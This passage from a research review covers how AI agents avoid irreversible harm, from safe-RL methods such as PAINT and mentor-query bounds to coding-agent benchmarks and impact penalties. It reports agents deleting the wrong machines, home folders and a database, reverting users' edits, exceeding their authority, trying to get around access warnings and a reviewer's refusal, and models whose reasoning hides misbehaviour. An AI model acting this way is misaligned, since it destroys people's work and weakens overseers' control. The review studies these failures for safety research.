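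A person can often tell an agent whether it is stuck, which the agent cannot determine from the order of events. But many methods for safe reinforcement learning assume that someone labels every state the agent visits. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) reduces this labeling by using the fact that once an agent is in an irreversible state, it stays in one until someone resets the environment. If the agent is not stuck at a given step, it was not stuck earlier in the run, so each run contains at most one moment at which the agent became stuck.

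A person can use binary search to find the moment when the agent got stuck. They check the middle of the run, then the middle of the first half if the agent was already stuck or the second half if it wasn't, and so on. A run of 500 steps needs at most nine labels. In a maze with trenches that the agent could not leave, the method, called PAINT, labelled all 200,000 visited states with 3,260 queries, or about eight per run.

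A classifier trained on the labels predicts whether a state is reversible. During training, the agent receives a lower reward for entering an irreversible state than any reward the task can give. The agent also asks for help when the predicted chance that its state is reversible falls below 50%, so nobody has to watch it. The person who resets the environment supplies new labels at the same time.

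| Task | Irreversible state | Labels | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | In a trench | 3,260 | Every 500 steps |
| Moving a mug | Mug outside the marked area | 1,021 | 80 |
| Inserting a peg | Peg off the table | 2,083 | 124 |
| Running robot | Robot on its back | 8,748 | About 750 |

On the mug and peg tasks, PAINT needed far fewer resets than either *Leave no Trace*, which requests a reset when its attempts to return fail, or an agent that learned reversibility from the order of events. A few thousand labels were therefore more useful than unlimited timestamps, which need no labeling but are an ambiguous sign of reversibility.

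However, an agent that uses PAINT still makes the mistake many times. In the maze, Xie and colleagues had the agent act at random once it predicted that it was stuck. This helped it learn considerably faster, because it saw more kinds of irreversible state, but nobody would want an agent to do this in a company's cloud account. The classifier also marked some parts of the maze as irreversible even though the agent could have left them. This did no harm because those parts were irrelevant to the task, but it means that the classifier learned which places to avoid, not reversibility itself. Xie and colleagues also assume that the best policy never enters an irreversible state, which is false for the Sokoban levels that require an irreversible push.

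They prove that errors in the classifier reduce the value of the learned policy by at most

2δ(R_max − R_min + ε) / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the classifier's largest error on any state, R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards, γ is the discount factor and ε is the extra penalty for being stuck. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, ε is negligible and γ is 0.99. The best possible policy is then worth at most 100. If δ is 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 200, so it guarantees nothing. To guarantee a loss of no more than 10, the error would have to be at most 0.0005 in every state, including states the agent has never visited.

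Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, ask people about actions as well as states, so a person can object before anything has happened. In their main example, a robot has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. Its model includes everything it needs for the task, but not the fact that pushing a box over a rug makes the rug dirty. The robot asks for feedback, learns to predict a penalty for each action and then replans.

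The task still comes first. The user sets a "slack", which is how much worse the robot may do at its task in order to avoid side effects. If the fastest route takes 20 steps and the fastest route around the rug takes 23, a slack of 3 is enough. Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Exact penalties for randomly chosen actions | People can rarely give an exact number |
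| Approval or disapproval of randomly chosen actions | A single action is hard to judge out of context |
| Corrections while the robot works | Someone has to watch the whole time |
| Demonstrations of the task | The robot learns nothing about places the person didn't go |

Corrections needed the fewest examples. In worlds of 15 by 15 squares, exact penalties and strict approval greatly reduced the damage after 500 queries. Demonstrations were less reliable, partly because the robot assumed that any action different from the person's was harmful.

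Feedback helped much less when the robot's description of the world left out the type of floor. The robot was told that pushing the box was fine in one place and unacceptable in another, but it couldn't tell the two places apart. An agent would have the same trouble if a person let it delete one file but not another because only the first had a backup, and the agent couldn't see the backups. Saisubramanian and colleagues also limit their method to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic. If the rug covers the whole floor, feedback cannot prevent the damage, so they suggest that a person change the room.

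### Asking a mentor in unfamiliar situations

Catastrophes need a stronger guarantee. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do at any step. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm. At each step t, the agent sees a situation xₜ and chooses an action yₜ, and μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the chance that the action avoids catastrophe. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of these numbers, and its regret is how far it falls short of the mentor:

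R_T = Π μₜ(xₜ, mentor's action) − Π μₜ(xₜ, yₜ)

Ordinary learning theory requires only that the average loss per step shrink over time. That is not enough when mistakes are irreversible, because an agent that runs a 1% risk at each of 1,000 steps has about a 0.004% chance of getting through all of them. The total extra risk has to shrink towards zero.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that this is impossible in general. Suppose the possible situations fall into a very large number of regions, and the right action in one reveals nothing about the right action in another. An agent that asks its mentor for help only occasionally will have no advice for most regions, so it has to guess and will often be wrong. In the worst case, it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The agent can avoid this only by asking all the time.

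The guarantee becomes possible with two further assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The other is "local generalization", which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If the agent is in situation x and uses the mentor's action from situation x′, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most

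L · ‖x − x′‖

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the situations and L is a constant. With L = 0.5 and a distance of 0.02, following the old advice adds at most a 1% risk.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following. It asks the mentor what to do at random times and lowers the weights of policies that predicted the wrong action. Learning the mentor's policy this way keeps mistakes rare. Before following one of the remaining policies, the algorithm finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose the action that policy recommends. If even that situation is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor, which keeps any mistakes small.

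If n numbers describe each situation, the regret, or extra risk, after T steps shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), while the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Both the regret and the share of steps with a question therefore approach zero, but more slowly when n is larger. The table shows these terms after a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing a situation | Regret term | Share of steps with a question |
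|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 97% |

These are worst-case bounds, so a real agent might do much better. But describing a company's cloud account would take far more than 100 numbers, and with that many, the theorem doesn't rule out an agent that asks about almost everything.

The 2024 guarantee covers only avoiding catastrophe. The 2025 paper extends it to agents that must also earn reward, in an MDP with irreversible actions, infinitely many states and no resets. It also uses a stricter comparison, judging the agent against where the mentor would have ended up from the same start. Some earlier definitions judge an agent only by how well it does from wherever it ends up, so an agent that has entered Hell counts as a success, because every action there is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues prove that the average shortfall per step and the rate of questions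 both approach zero. The bound on the shortfall again shrinks slowly when n is large. With n = 10, halving it takes about four million times as many steps.

The guarantees are only as good as the mentor, and the agent must recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. On a computer, situations that look almost identical can have completely different consequences. The PocketOS agent deleted a volume that had the same name in the test system and in the live one. If a mentor had earlier approved a deletion in the test system, an agent that measured similarity by the text of the command would have seen nothing unfamiliar. Local generalization holds only if the description of a situation includes the facts that matter, in this case which system the volume belongs to.

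### What language models know from text

A language model has read about a great many mistakes that other people made, in manuals, forum posts and reports of outages. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tested whether small models act on this kind of knowledge. They built EffectWorld, a simulated office in which an agent uses 18 tools to manage contacts, meetings, emails and tasks. Each tool has a declared effect:

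- **Pure:** it only calculates something, such as the date of next Friday.
- **Read:** it looks something up.
- **Write:** it makes a change that someone can correct later, such as moving a meeting.
- **Destructive:** it deletes data, reaches other people or moves money.

Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients will have read it, even though the mailbox only gains a message.

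A program called a replay verifier repeats the agent's recorded calls in a fresh copy of the office. It checks that the user agreed to every destructive call, that the agent did not repeat an action such as creating a meeting, and that the agent looked at the current state of anything before changing it. The verifier works from the declarations, so it needs no human or AI judge.

The main model was Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters. Its instructions required it to confirm before any irreversible action but did not specify which tools were destructive. In 498 tasks, it made 94 deletions and sends without confirmation. It asked before about two thirds of the deletions but rarely before sending an email. It may not have counted sending an email as irreversible, or it may have known that it was and failed to apply the rule. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these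 explanations.

Kovalenko and Redchych then fine-tuned the model on examples of correct behaviour. On new tasks of the same kinds, its success rate rose from 53% to 99%, and the unconfirmed calls stopped. On a harder set that included unfamiliar kinds of task, success rose from 52% to 81%, and safety violations fell from 0.15 to 0.003 per task.

They also tried to teach the model from mistakes. They made 7,580 pairs of responses, each pairing a good next step with a bad one from the same point in a conversation. In some pairs, the good response asked for permission to delete something and the bad one deleted it without asking. They trained models on these pairs using three methods, but none of those models completed more of the held-out tasks than a control model that had spent the same extra time training on good examples alone. If this is also true of larger models, designers may not need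 a big collection of recorded mistakes, though they would still need someone who knows the correct behaviour.

The fine-tuned models were less careful with tools they had never seen. Kovalenko and Redchych tested this in a simulated online shop with 17 new tools and 547 tasks. The last column counts purchases, cancellations and refunds that the user had not confirmed.

| Training | Tasks completed | Unconfirmed calls |
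|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 7 |
| Good examples | 83% | 24 |
| Good examples, with effects written into the tool descriptions | 84% | 19 |
| Good examples, including requests that no available tool fits | 74% | 64 |
| Good examples, then more good examples (control) | 84% | 24 |
| Good examples, then good and bad pairs (a method called DPO) | 67% | 5 |

The model without fine-tuning was more careful in the shop than any model fine-tuned only on good examples. When the task was to buy something, the fine-tuned models paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 cases, and if the user then objected to the wording of the answer, they paid again. Three other small models followed the same pattern, making one or two unconfirmed calls before fine-tuning and 6 to 45 afterwards.

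Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the models had learned to confirm before using particular tools, but not before destructive actions in general. The training data never showed them the declared effects. Adding the effects to the descriptions made only a small difference, which was not statistically significant. The bad examples used in DPO did affect confirmation, making the model more careful in the shop, but the model also completed far fewer tasks and did not improve overall.

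All these models have 4 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that companies use for serious work. Larger models do have related problems. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a 2026 study by Li in which frontier agents repeated an action in 56% to 74% of cases when they didn't yet know whether it had succeeded, or when the same request arrived twice. They also cite ClawsBench, which found unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of runs with simulated email, calendar and document services.

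These figures measure what agents do, which can differ from what they would predict if asked. An agent may be able to explain that an email can't be unsent and then send one anyway. A test of prediction would ask the model to rate how reversible an action is before taking it, then compare the rating with what happened when someone tried to undo the action. Waghmare and Sufi's recovery experiments could supply some of those outcomes. Systems such as POLAR avoid relying on the agent's own judgement by blocking calls that are hard to reverse.

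### Practising on simulated tools

EffectWorld also shows how simulated tools can replace real experience. The 94 unconfirmed calls deleted no real data and reached no real inboxes, and Kovalenko and Redchych could restart the office as often as they liked. But programming every tool takes a lot of work. They describe an earlier system, ToolEmu, that uses a language model to imitate the tools, so researchers can see risky actions without the consequences. A learned world model goes further and predicts how the whole environment will respond, as Pham and colleagues' model did for conversations.

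These simulations can provide the resets and examples of failure that a live account lacks. They can teach an agent that deleting a volume may destroy its backups, but not whether a particular company has another copy. The agent would still need to look that up or ask.

A simulator that wrongly treats an action as reversible can do more harm than one that wrongly treats it as permanent. Suppose an agent had been trained in a simulator that applied Railway's 48-hour delay to API deletions before Railway itself did. The agent would have learned to delete volumes through the API without hesitation. If the simulator had instead treated every deletion as permanent, the agent would only have asked some unnecessary questions.

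Planning can make an agent more likely to take an irreversible action that its world model has misclassified as safe. Suppose that the model correctly classifies 99% of irreversible actions and that its errors are independent. If an agent looking for the quickest way to finish a task considers 100 irreversible shortcuts, the chance that at least one looks safe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A planner that searches for a safe-looking shortcut will then find it.

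Saisubramanian and colleagues found that such errors can greatly reduce performance. They adapted Krakovna and colleagues' penalty to use a model of side effects learned from randomly chosen queries, and it performed poorly however many queries they allowed. With a perfect model, the same penalty did much better and sometimes came close to the best possible result.

Simulated users can mislead an agent too. The user in EffectWorld is a script that agrees to every proposal it recognises, even a proposal to cancel the wrong meeting, and the verifier then counts the action as confirmed. An agent trained with this user could learn to treat confirmation as a formality, because the user never refuses. The fine-tuned models also never learned to ask which of two contacts with the same name the user meant. One of these models invited the wrong person in 22 of 45 scheduling tasks where two contacts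 shared a name.

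## Do language-model agents interfere and offset?

OpenAI has also used a simulated user to train coding agents not to destroy people's work. Such destruction looks a lot like interference with other people's changes. In theory, interference and offsetting (undoing one's own wanted effects) both come from an impact penalty. These coding agents have no such penalty, so any resemblance needs another explanation.

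### When a user edits the same files

People and coding agents often change the same code. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that users had made changes in 59% of the sessions in a public dataset. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of its coding models, Codex models were more likely to attempt actions that destroy data when they came across a user's edits during a task, but OpenAI doesn't say how much more likely.

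To fix this, OpenAI added a simulated user to the model's reinforcement learning. The user made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and the agent received a reward if it did not revert them. In Codex CLI, the command-line version of the agent, OpenAI also instructed the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. On a new test of whether models preserve users' changes and avoid destructive actions, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88, compared with 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex. The two models may differ in other ways, so the new training may not account for the whole improvement.

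This is the closest behaviour to interference that companies have reported. But under Krakovna and colleagues' formal definition, an agent has an incentive to interfere only if it would gain by acting even with no task reward. The Codex models had no impact penalty or safety bonus, so they had no such incentive.

An ordinary task reward can lead to the same behaviour. Tan and colleagues point out that most coding benchmarks have the agent work alone and score only the final version of the code. Suppose training works the same way, and an agent earns 1 point if every test passes. If a user's unfinished edit makes one test fail, the agent earns 0 by leaving the edit alone and 1 by reverting it, because the user's work doesn't count towards the score. An agent that has always worked alone also has no reason to expect changes by anyone else, so it may treat an unexpected edit as its own mistake.

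Leaving every edit alone would also be a mistake. Tan and colleagues tested nine models on 200 software repair tasks. When the agent reached the relevant code, their program inserted a small, plausible edit that conflicted with the task, along with a message from the simulated user. It did this up to three times. On average, the models' success rate was 7.7 percentage points lower than when they worked alone. In 63.3% of the failed runs, the agent kept the user's conflicting code. In others, it replaced the code without properly checking the result.

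Claude Opus 4.8 fell only from 85.2% to 83.3% and GPT-5.5 from 80.5% to 79.2%, while Qwen3-Coder-480B fell from 57.2% to 40.7%. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to protect users' work, so this kind of training does not seem to prevent a model from correcting a user's mistake.

Agents can also overwrite existing work because they trust an outdated document. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested 40 projects in which AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for coding agents, no longer matched the code. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. Anthropic's Claude Code never rewrote existing code, although it usually followed the outdated file when writing new code. Adding one sentence to the instructions stopped Codex CLI's rewrites. These rewrites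 are the opposite of what interference theory predicts, because a penalty for departing from the starting state would have discouraged them.

The agent's tools can protect other people's edits too. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports tests in which Claude Code's file-writing tool rejected a write if the file had changed since the agent last read it. The equivalent tools in Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI overwrote the newer edit, as did shell commands in all three products. But when real models chose the actions, the other person's edit survived in all 99 valid runs, because the agent either reread the file or added text to the end. The agents in these runs showed no general tendency to remove other people's changes.

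### Separating the agent's changes from the user's

An agent undoing its work in a shared folder must distinguish its own changes from others'. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes training agents to revert their own changes after long runs while protecting the work of simulated users. The table shows the results, with 1 as the best possible score.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
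|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids destructive actions | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Reverts its own changes perfectly | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Preserves the user's work | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.5 was much better than GPT-5.4 at reverting its own changes, but only slightly better at preserving the user's work. If the scores are shares of runs and a perfect reversion has to leave the user's work intact, GPT-5.4 reverted its changes perfectly in about a third of the runs in which it preserved the user's work (0.18/0.53), and GPT-5.5 did so in about nine tenths (0.52/0.57). GPT-5.5 would still have damaged the user's work in 43% of runs. OpenAI chose difficult cases with long runs, so the rate of damage in ordinary use is probably much lower.

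GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than its predecessor on both reversion measures, even though OpenAI had rewarded it for leaving users' edits alone. It may have learned to leave those edits alone during a task, but not to tell them apart from its own changes when it later had to undo its own work. If it had learned never to revert anything, it should have preserved almost all of the users' work.

None of these scores measures offsetting, because the agent's task in these tests is to undo the changes, and an agent that never offsets anything could still score 1.0 on reversion.

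Coding agents may have little reason to offset if their reward depends on the final version of the code, because an agent that fixes a bug and then removes the fix loses the reward. Vika similarly proposed rewarding an agent for as long as its task remains done. Such a reward doesn't protect a user's edits unless the designer adds that protection, as OpenAI did with its simulated user.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

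OpenAI tested whether agents using its next generation of models could complete tasks without overwriting changes and data that it had deliberately put in their way. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives two scores for each model.

| Model | Avoids overwriting | Avoids overwriting and completes the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
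| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three new models, failed to avoid overwriting 17% of the time, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. Some of the difference may be because OpenAI stopped relying on the extra cautious instructions it gave earlier models and trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting without them.

An agent can avoid overwriting other people's changes by doing nothing, so the combined score also requires it to complete the task. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tie on this score, so GPT-5.6 Sol's extra overwriting did not lead to more successful runs. Each model completed the task and left other people's changes intact in less than half of its runs.

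OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on other tests.

| Undesired behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome in a simulated workplace | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Destructive action in a simulated workplace | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Looking for a way around an access warning | 64% | 19% |
| Trying to get around a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
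| Severe misbehaviour in simulated internal coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The workplace figures come from runs without OpenAI's usual rules about when to ask the user for confirmation. With those rules, neither model took destructive actions. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so its good results may partly reflect that awareness. These tests suggest Astra stays within its limits more often, but they don't show whether it can tell its own changes from a user's.

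### Three virtual machines and several home directories

The GPT-5.6 card describes an incident inside OpenAI in which a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete remote virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. The agent couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking. It ended active processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that this may have destroyed uncommitted work on machine 6, and stopped after the user objected.

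This was an error of scope. The agent wasn't interfering, because it wasn't reversing anyone's change, and it wasn't offsetting, because it was trying to carry out a deletion rather than undo something it had achieved. OpenAI attributes such misbehaviour to overeagerness and to reading instructions too permissively, with the model assuming it may do anything the user hasn't clearly prohibited. OpenAI also suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings contributed, and notes that instructions to keep going can make the problem worse.

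In July 2026, users reported larger losses. One developer lost nearly everything on a Mac, according to Techzine. Days later, according to Slashdot, the software engineer Bruno Lemos said GPT-5.6 had deleted an entire production database.

Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex, as explaining that the file deletions usually happened when the agent had full access to the computer, with neither a sandbox (a restricted area in which it can act) nor an automatic reviewer. On most computers, the setting $HOME holds the location of the user's personal folder. The model tried to point $HOME at a temporary folder and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This could happen if, for example, the change applied to only one command and the clean-up command still used the old location.

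The deletion of home folders is the closest of these incidents to offsetting, because the agent was apparently cleaning up after itself. But nobody wanted to keep the temporary folder, so deleting it would have been harmless. The agent deleted the wrong folder by mistake. Sottiaux's explanation concerns files and doesn't show why the model deleted Lemos's database. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI told users the deletions were extremely rare and planned extra safeguards.

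Claude has made similar mistakes. Willison (2025) quotes a deletion command in which Claude Code listed three project folders and, by accident, the user's home folder. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes another case to a collision between variables. Both cases look much more like errors in writing commands than attempts to restore an earlier state.

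A user of the later GPT-6 Sol, lasertiger, also reported that the agent seriously overstepped its task. Asked to reboot a server, it reportedly damaged the server's system software and caused losses of more than $10,000 (*Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*). Nobody appears to have confirmed the report.

### How often agents exceed their authority

Individual incidents don't show how common these errors are. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test of 286 tasks, expanded from 44 real cases in which an agent had done more than its user allowed. Each task has an instruction, a definition of success and a list of actions that the user had not authorised. For example, a user might ask an agent to diagnose an error and consult a forum, and the agent might also post the user's private code there.

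The agent always had a way to complete the task within its authority, but nothing blocked it from exceeding that authority. A simulated user answered questions but did not volunteer where the limits were. Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses (the programs that connect a model to its tools), for 6,864 runs.

Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate for individual setups ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both with high reasoning effort and OpenAI's harness. The next table compares different conditions.

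| Comparison | Runs in which the agent exceeded its authority |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pressure / malicious instructions in the environment | 23.5% / 17.6% |
| Low / high reasoning effort | 19.3% / 19.1% |
| Action with / without direct harm | 17.9% / 20.8% |
| Agent asked the user before finishing / didn't ask | 14.0% / 21.6% |

Ordinary pressures include a vague instruction, an outdated instruction and a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden one. In matched tasks, these led to more unauthorised actions than malicious instructions did. The difference between harmful and harmless actions was not statistically significant, so the agents did not reliably take more care when the consequences were worse.

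Asking the user may help an agent stay within its authority, but agents that ask may also be more careful in general. Zhang and colleagues say that researchers would need to test this with real users, who can be unavailable, inconsistent or tired of answering questions.

Zhang and colleagues built every task around a known temptation, so the 19.2% figure does not measure how often agents exceed their authority in everyday tasks. On the other hand, the test would miss unauthorised actions that are not on the prepared list, and because each run was limited to about five minutes and 35 turns, it would also miss problems that develop over several days. A human reviewer agreed with the automated judge about unauthorised actions in 97 of 100 sampled runs.

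Two earlier tests show how much the rate depends on the setup. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, ran about 7,500 tests on 500 scenarios. In one, a user asks for a casual tidy-up of a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and an old-looking file with the only copy of a company's production credentials. Three of the four coding agents they tried deleted the credentials. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate of unauthorised actions across all scenarios varied widely between products:

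| Product | Runs with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% |

Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands' low rate to its asking before it continues. That rate excludes runs that timed out. They disabled the other products' permission checks for the test, so their rates don't describe how those products behave with the checks on.

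The other test, *SNARE* (2026), used scenarios designed to provoke overeager behaviour and found it in 19.51% of harmless tasks over 10,000 runs. The match with Zhang and colleagues' 19.2% is probably a coincidence, since the scenarios, models and scoring differ. None of these overall rates separates deleting another person's work from reading a password or sending an unauthorised message, so they don't show how common interference is.

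### Why agents undo or delete other people's work

The evidence supports several explanations that don't involve an impact penalty. Task pressure fits the virtual machine incident well, since the agent met an obstacle to its task and found a substitute. It also fits GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to get around access warnings in 64% of runs. But task pressure can't be the whole explanation. In Zhang and colleagues' test, setups that completed more tasks didn't exceed their authority any more or less often, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall.

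Poor tracking of who changed what better explains the loss of users' edits. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 sometimes acted as though existing work was its own, and did so more often than GPT-5.4 in simulated internal coding work. The low scores for preserving users' work during a reversion also fit this explanation, as do Tan and colleagues' runs in which agents missed a change. Poor tracking doesn't explain the virtual machine incident, though, because the agent knew it hadn't found the machines the user had named.

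Agents may also have a habit of tidying up. People often want a coding agent to remove temporary files and submit only the changes a task needs, and training could turn this into a general tendency to clear away anything unexpected. Excessive clean-up was among the most common kinds of unauthorised action in most of the setups Qu and colleagues tested. This habit would most closely resemble an impact penalty, because the agent would treat a workspace without unexplained changes as the correct state. However, no published test has isolated such a habit, and an agent asked to tidy a folder has an ordinary reason to delete things.

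Unclear permission makes all of these problems worse. In a smaller set of paired tests, Qu and colleagues removed the statement of what the user had authorised, and Claude Code's rate of unauthorised actions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 3.9% to 15.8%. In a simulated cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, but in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. An agent driven by an impact penalty would have no obvious reason to respond this strongly to a change in wording.

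### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better test could build on Tan and colleagues' method. In their experiment, the edits always conflicted with the task, and the agent always learned from a message that the user had made them. A new experiment could vary both conditions. An agent would repair a bug in a shared repository while a simulated colleague edited one of the files, and researchers would count how often the agent reverted the edit.

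| Explanation | What to vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Task pressure | Whether the edit blocks the task | The agent mostly reverts edits that block it |
| Poor tracking | Whether a reliable log names the person who made the edit | Reverts become much rarer when the log names the colleague |
| Tidying habit | Whether the instructions ask for a clean workspace | The agent reverts more harmless edits, even when it knows who made them |
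| Permissive reading | Whether the instructions forbid changing a colleague's work | A clear prohibition stops most reverts |

Researchers should test these conditions in combination, because a prohibition can't help an agent that doesn't know which edits belong to the colleague. If the rate of reverts fell from 20% to 10%, about 200 runs in each of the two groups would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. That is far fewer than Zhang and colleagues' 6,864 runs.

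To look for interference in the theoretical sense, researchers could give the agent access to the repository and no task except to wait, then have the colleague delete a file. An agent that restored the file would be acting as though it had a penalty for departing from the starting state. Researchers could also train a second copy of the model with an explicit penalty of this kind. If the penalised copy restored the file and the ordinary copy left it deleted, the ordinary model's reverts during tasks would need one of the other explanations.

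To test for offsetting, researchers could let the agent finish a change that the user wanted and then leave the session open. If the agent removed the change without being asked, it would be offsetting. Researchers could then ask it to clean up after itself. If it deleted the wanted change along with its temporary files, it might have misunderstood the request, so the version without a request would give clearer evidence.

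The agent's written reasoning could help explain its choices, but it may be unreliable. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol described planned deletions and reversions more explicitly than GPT-5.5 did, whereas GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less likely to reveal misbehaviour. The experiment should therefore rely mainly on which edits remain under each condition.

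## Have impact measures been applied to language-model agents?

Researchers have very rarely given a language-model agent an explicit impact penalty. Only one work from 2025 or 2026 appears to adapt the AUP formula to these agents, and it replaces the part that measures attainable futures. A few others use related ideas, such as searching for a way to undo a tool call or calculating how likely an agent is to reach a harmful state. No published work appears to calculate relative reachability or the future-task bonus for a language-model agent with real tools.

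### Scores in place of attainable values

The one direct descendant of AUP is Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), which William Overman and Mohsen Bayati present in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They see three obstacles to using AUP itself. The designer has to learn the best attainable value for every auxiliary goal, has no principled way to choose the penalty's weight, and gets no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm.

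In CCO, a primary model gives each available action a in state s a utility U(s, a). One of the actions is a cautious baseline, a₀, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. Several evaluators, which can be smaller language models, then score every action. If qᵢ(s, a) is evaluator i's score, the penalty is

Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

and the agent takes the action with the highest value of

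U_λ(s, a) = U(s, a) − λ · Δ(s, a)

This is AUP's penalty, except that it uses scores instead of attainable values and doesn't divide by a scale. The program compares each action with a₀ in the same state, so it keeps the stepwise baseline.

Suppose three evaluators rate how worrying each action is. The last three columns give U_λ for different weights.

| Action | Scores | Utility | Penalty Δ | λ = 0 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.5 |
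|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2, 3, 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | **0.2** |
| A | 2, 4, 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | **0.55** | 0.1 |
| B | 7, 8, 3 | 0.9 | 11 | **0.9** | 0.35 | −4.6 |

With no penalty, the agent chooses B. It switches to A once the penalty weight passes 0.03, and to the baseline once the weight reaches 0.4.

### A weight that responds to bad outcomes

The designer doesn't choose the weight in CCO. The program adjusts it after every step:

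λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here ℓₜ is the loss, which in the simplest case is 1 after a bad outcome and 0 after a good one. The designer sets α, the acceptable rate of bad outcomes, and η, which scales each adjustment. If both are 0.1, a bad outcome raises the weight by 0.09 and a good one lowers it by 0.01, so one bad outcome for every nine good ones leaves the weight where it was.

Overman and Bayati prove that after step t, counting from 0, the average loss is at most

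α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / (t + 1)

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the agent choose the baseline in every state. The proof adds up all the adjustments. Many bad outcomes would push the weight up to λ̄, but from there the agent takes only the baseline action, which by assumption causes no loss. The weight therefore can't rise much further, and this limits how many bad outcomes there can have been. The result holds even if an adversary chooses the situations that the agent meets.

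In the example, λ̄ is 0.4. If the weight starts at 0, the guaranteed limit is 15% after 100 steps and 10.5% after 1,000. Suppose the agent faces the same three actions at every step, and that B always causes a bad outcome while A never does. The agent tries B, the weight jumps to 0.09 and the agent switches to A. Each harmless step then lowers the weight, until the agent tries B again. It soon settles into choosing B every tenth step, and causes 11 bad outcomes in the first 100 steps. That is within the guarantee, but the rule in effect lets the agent cause bad outcomes at a rate of about α even though A is available and safe at every step.

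### Results in text games

Overman and Bayati tested CCO on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which players can often gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each available action was. Five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 each scored the actions on one ethical question, such as honesty or fairness. Separate calls to Sonnet counted each action's ethical violations. The games have no "do nothing" action, so the baseline was the action with the fewest violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum. They ran each setting ten times on each of two games, with 100 steps per run.

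| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| CCO, 5% target | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| CCO, 10% target | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
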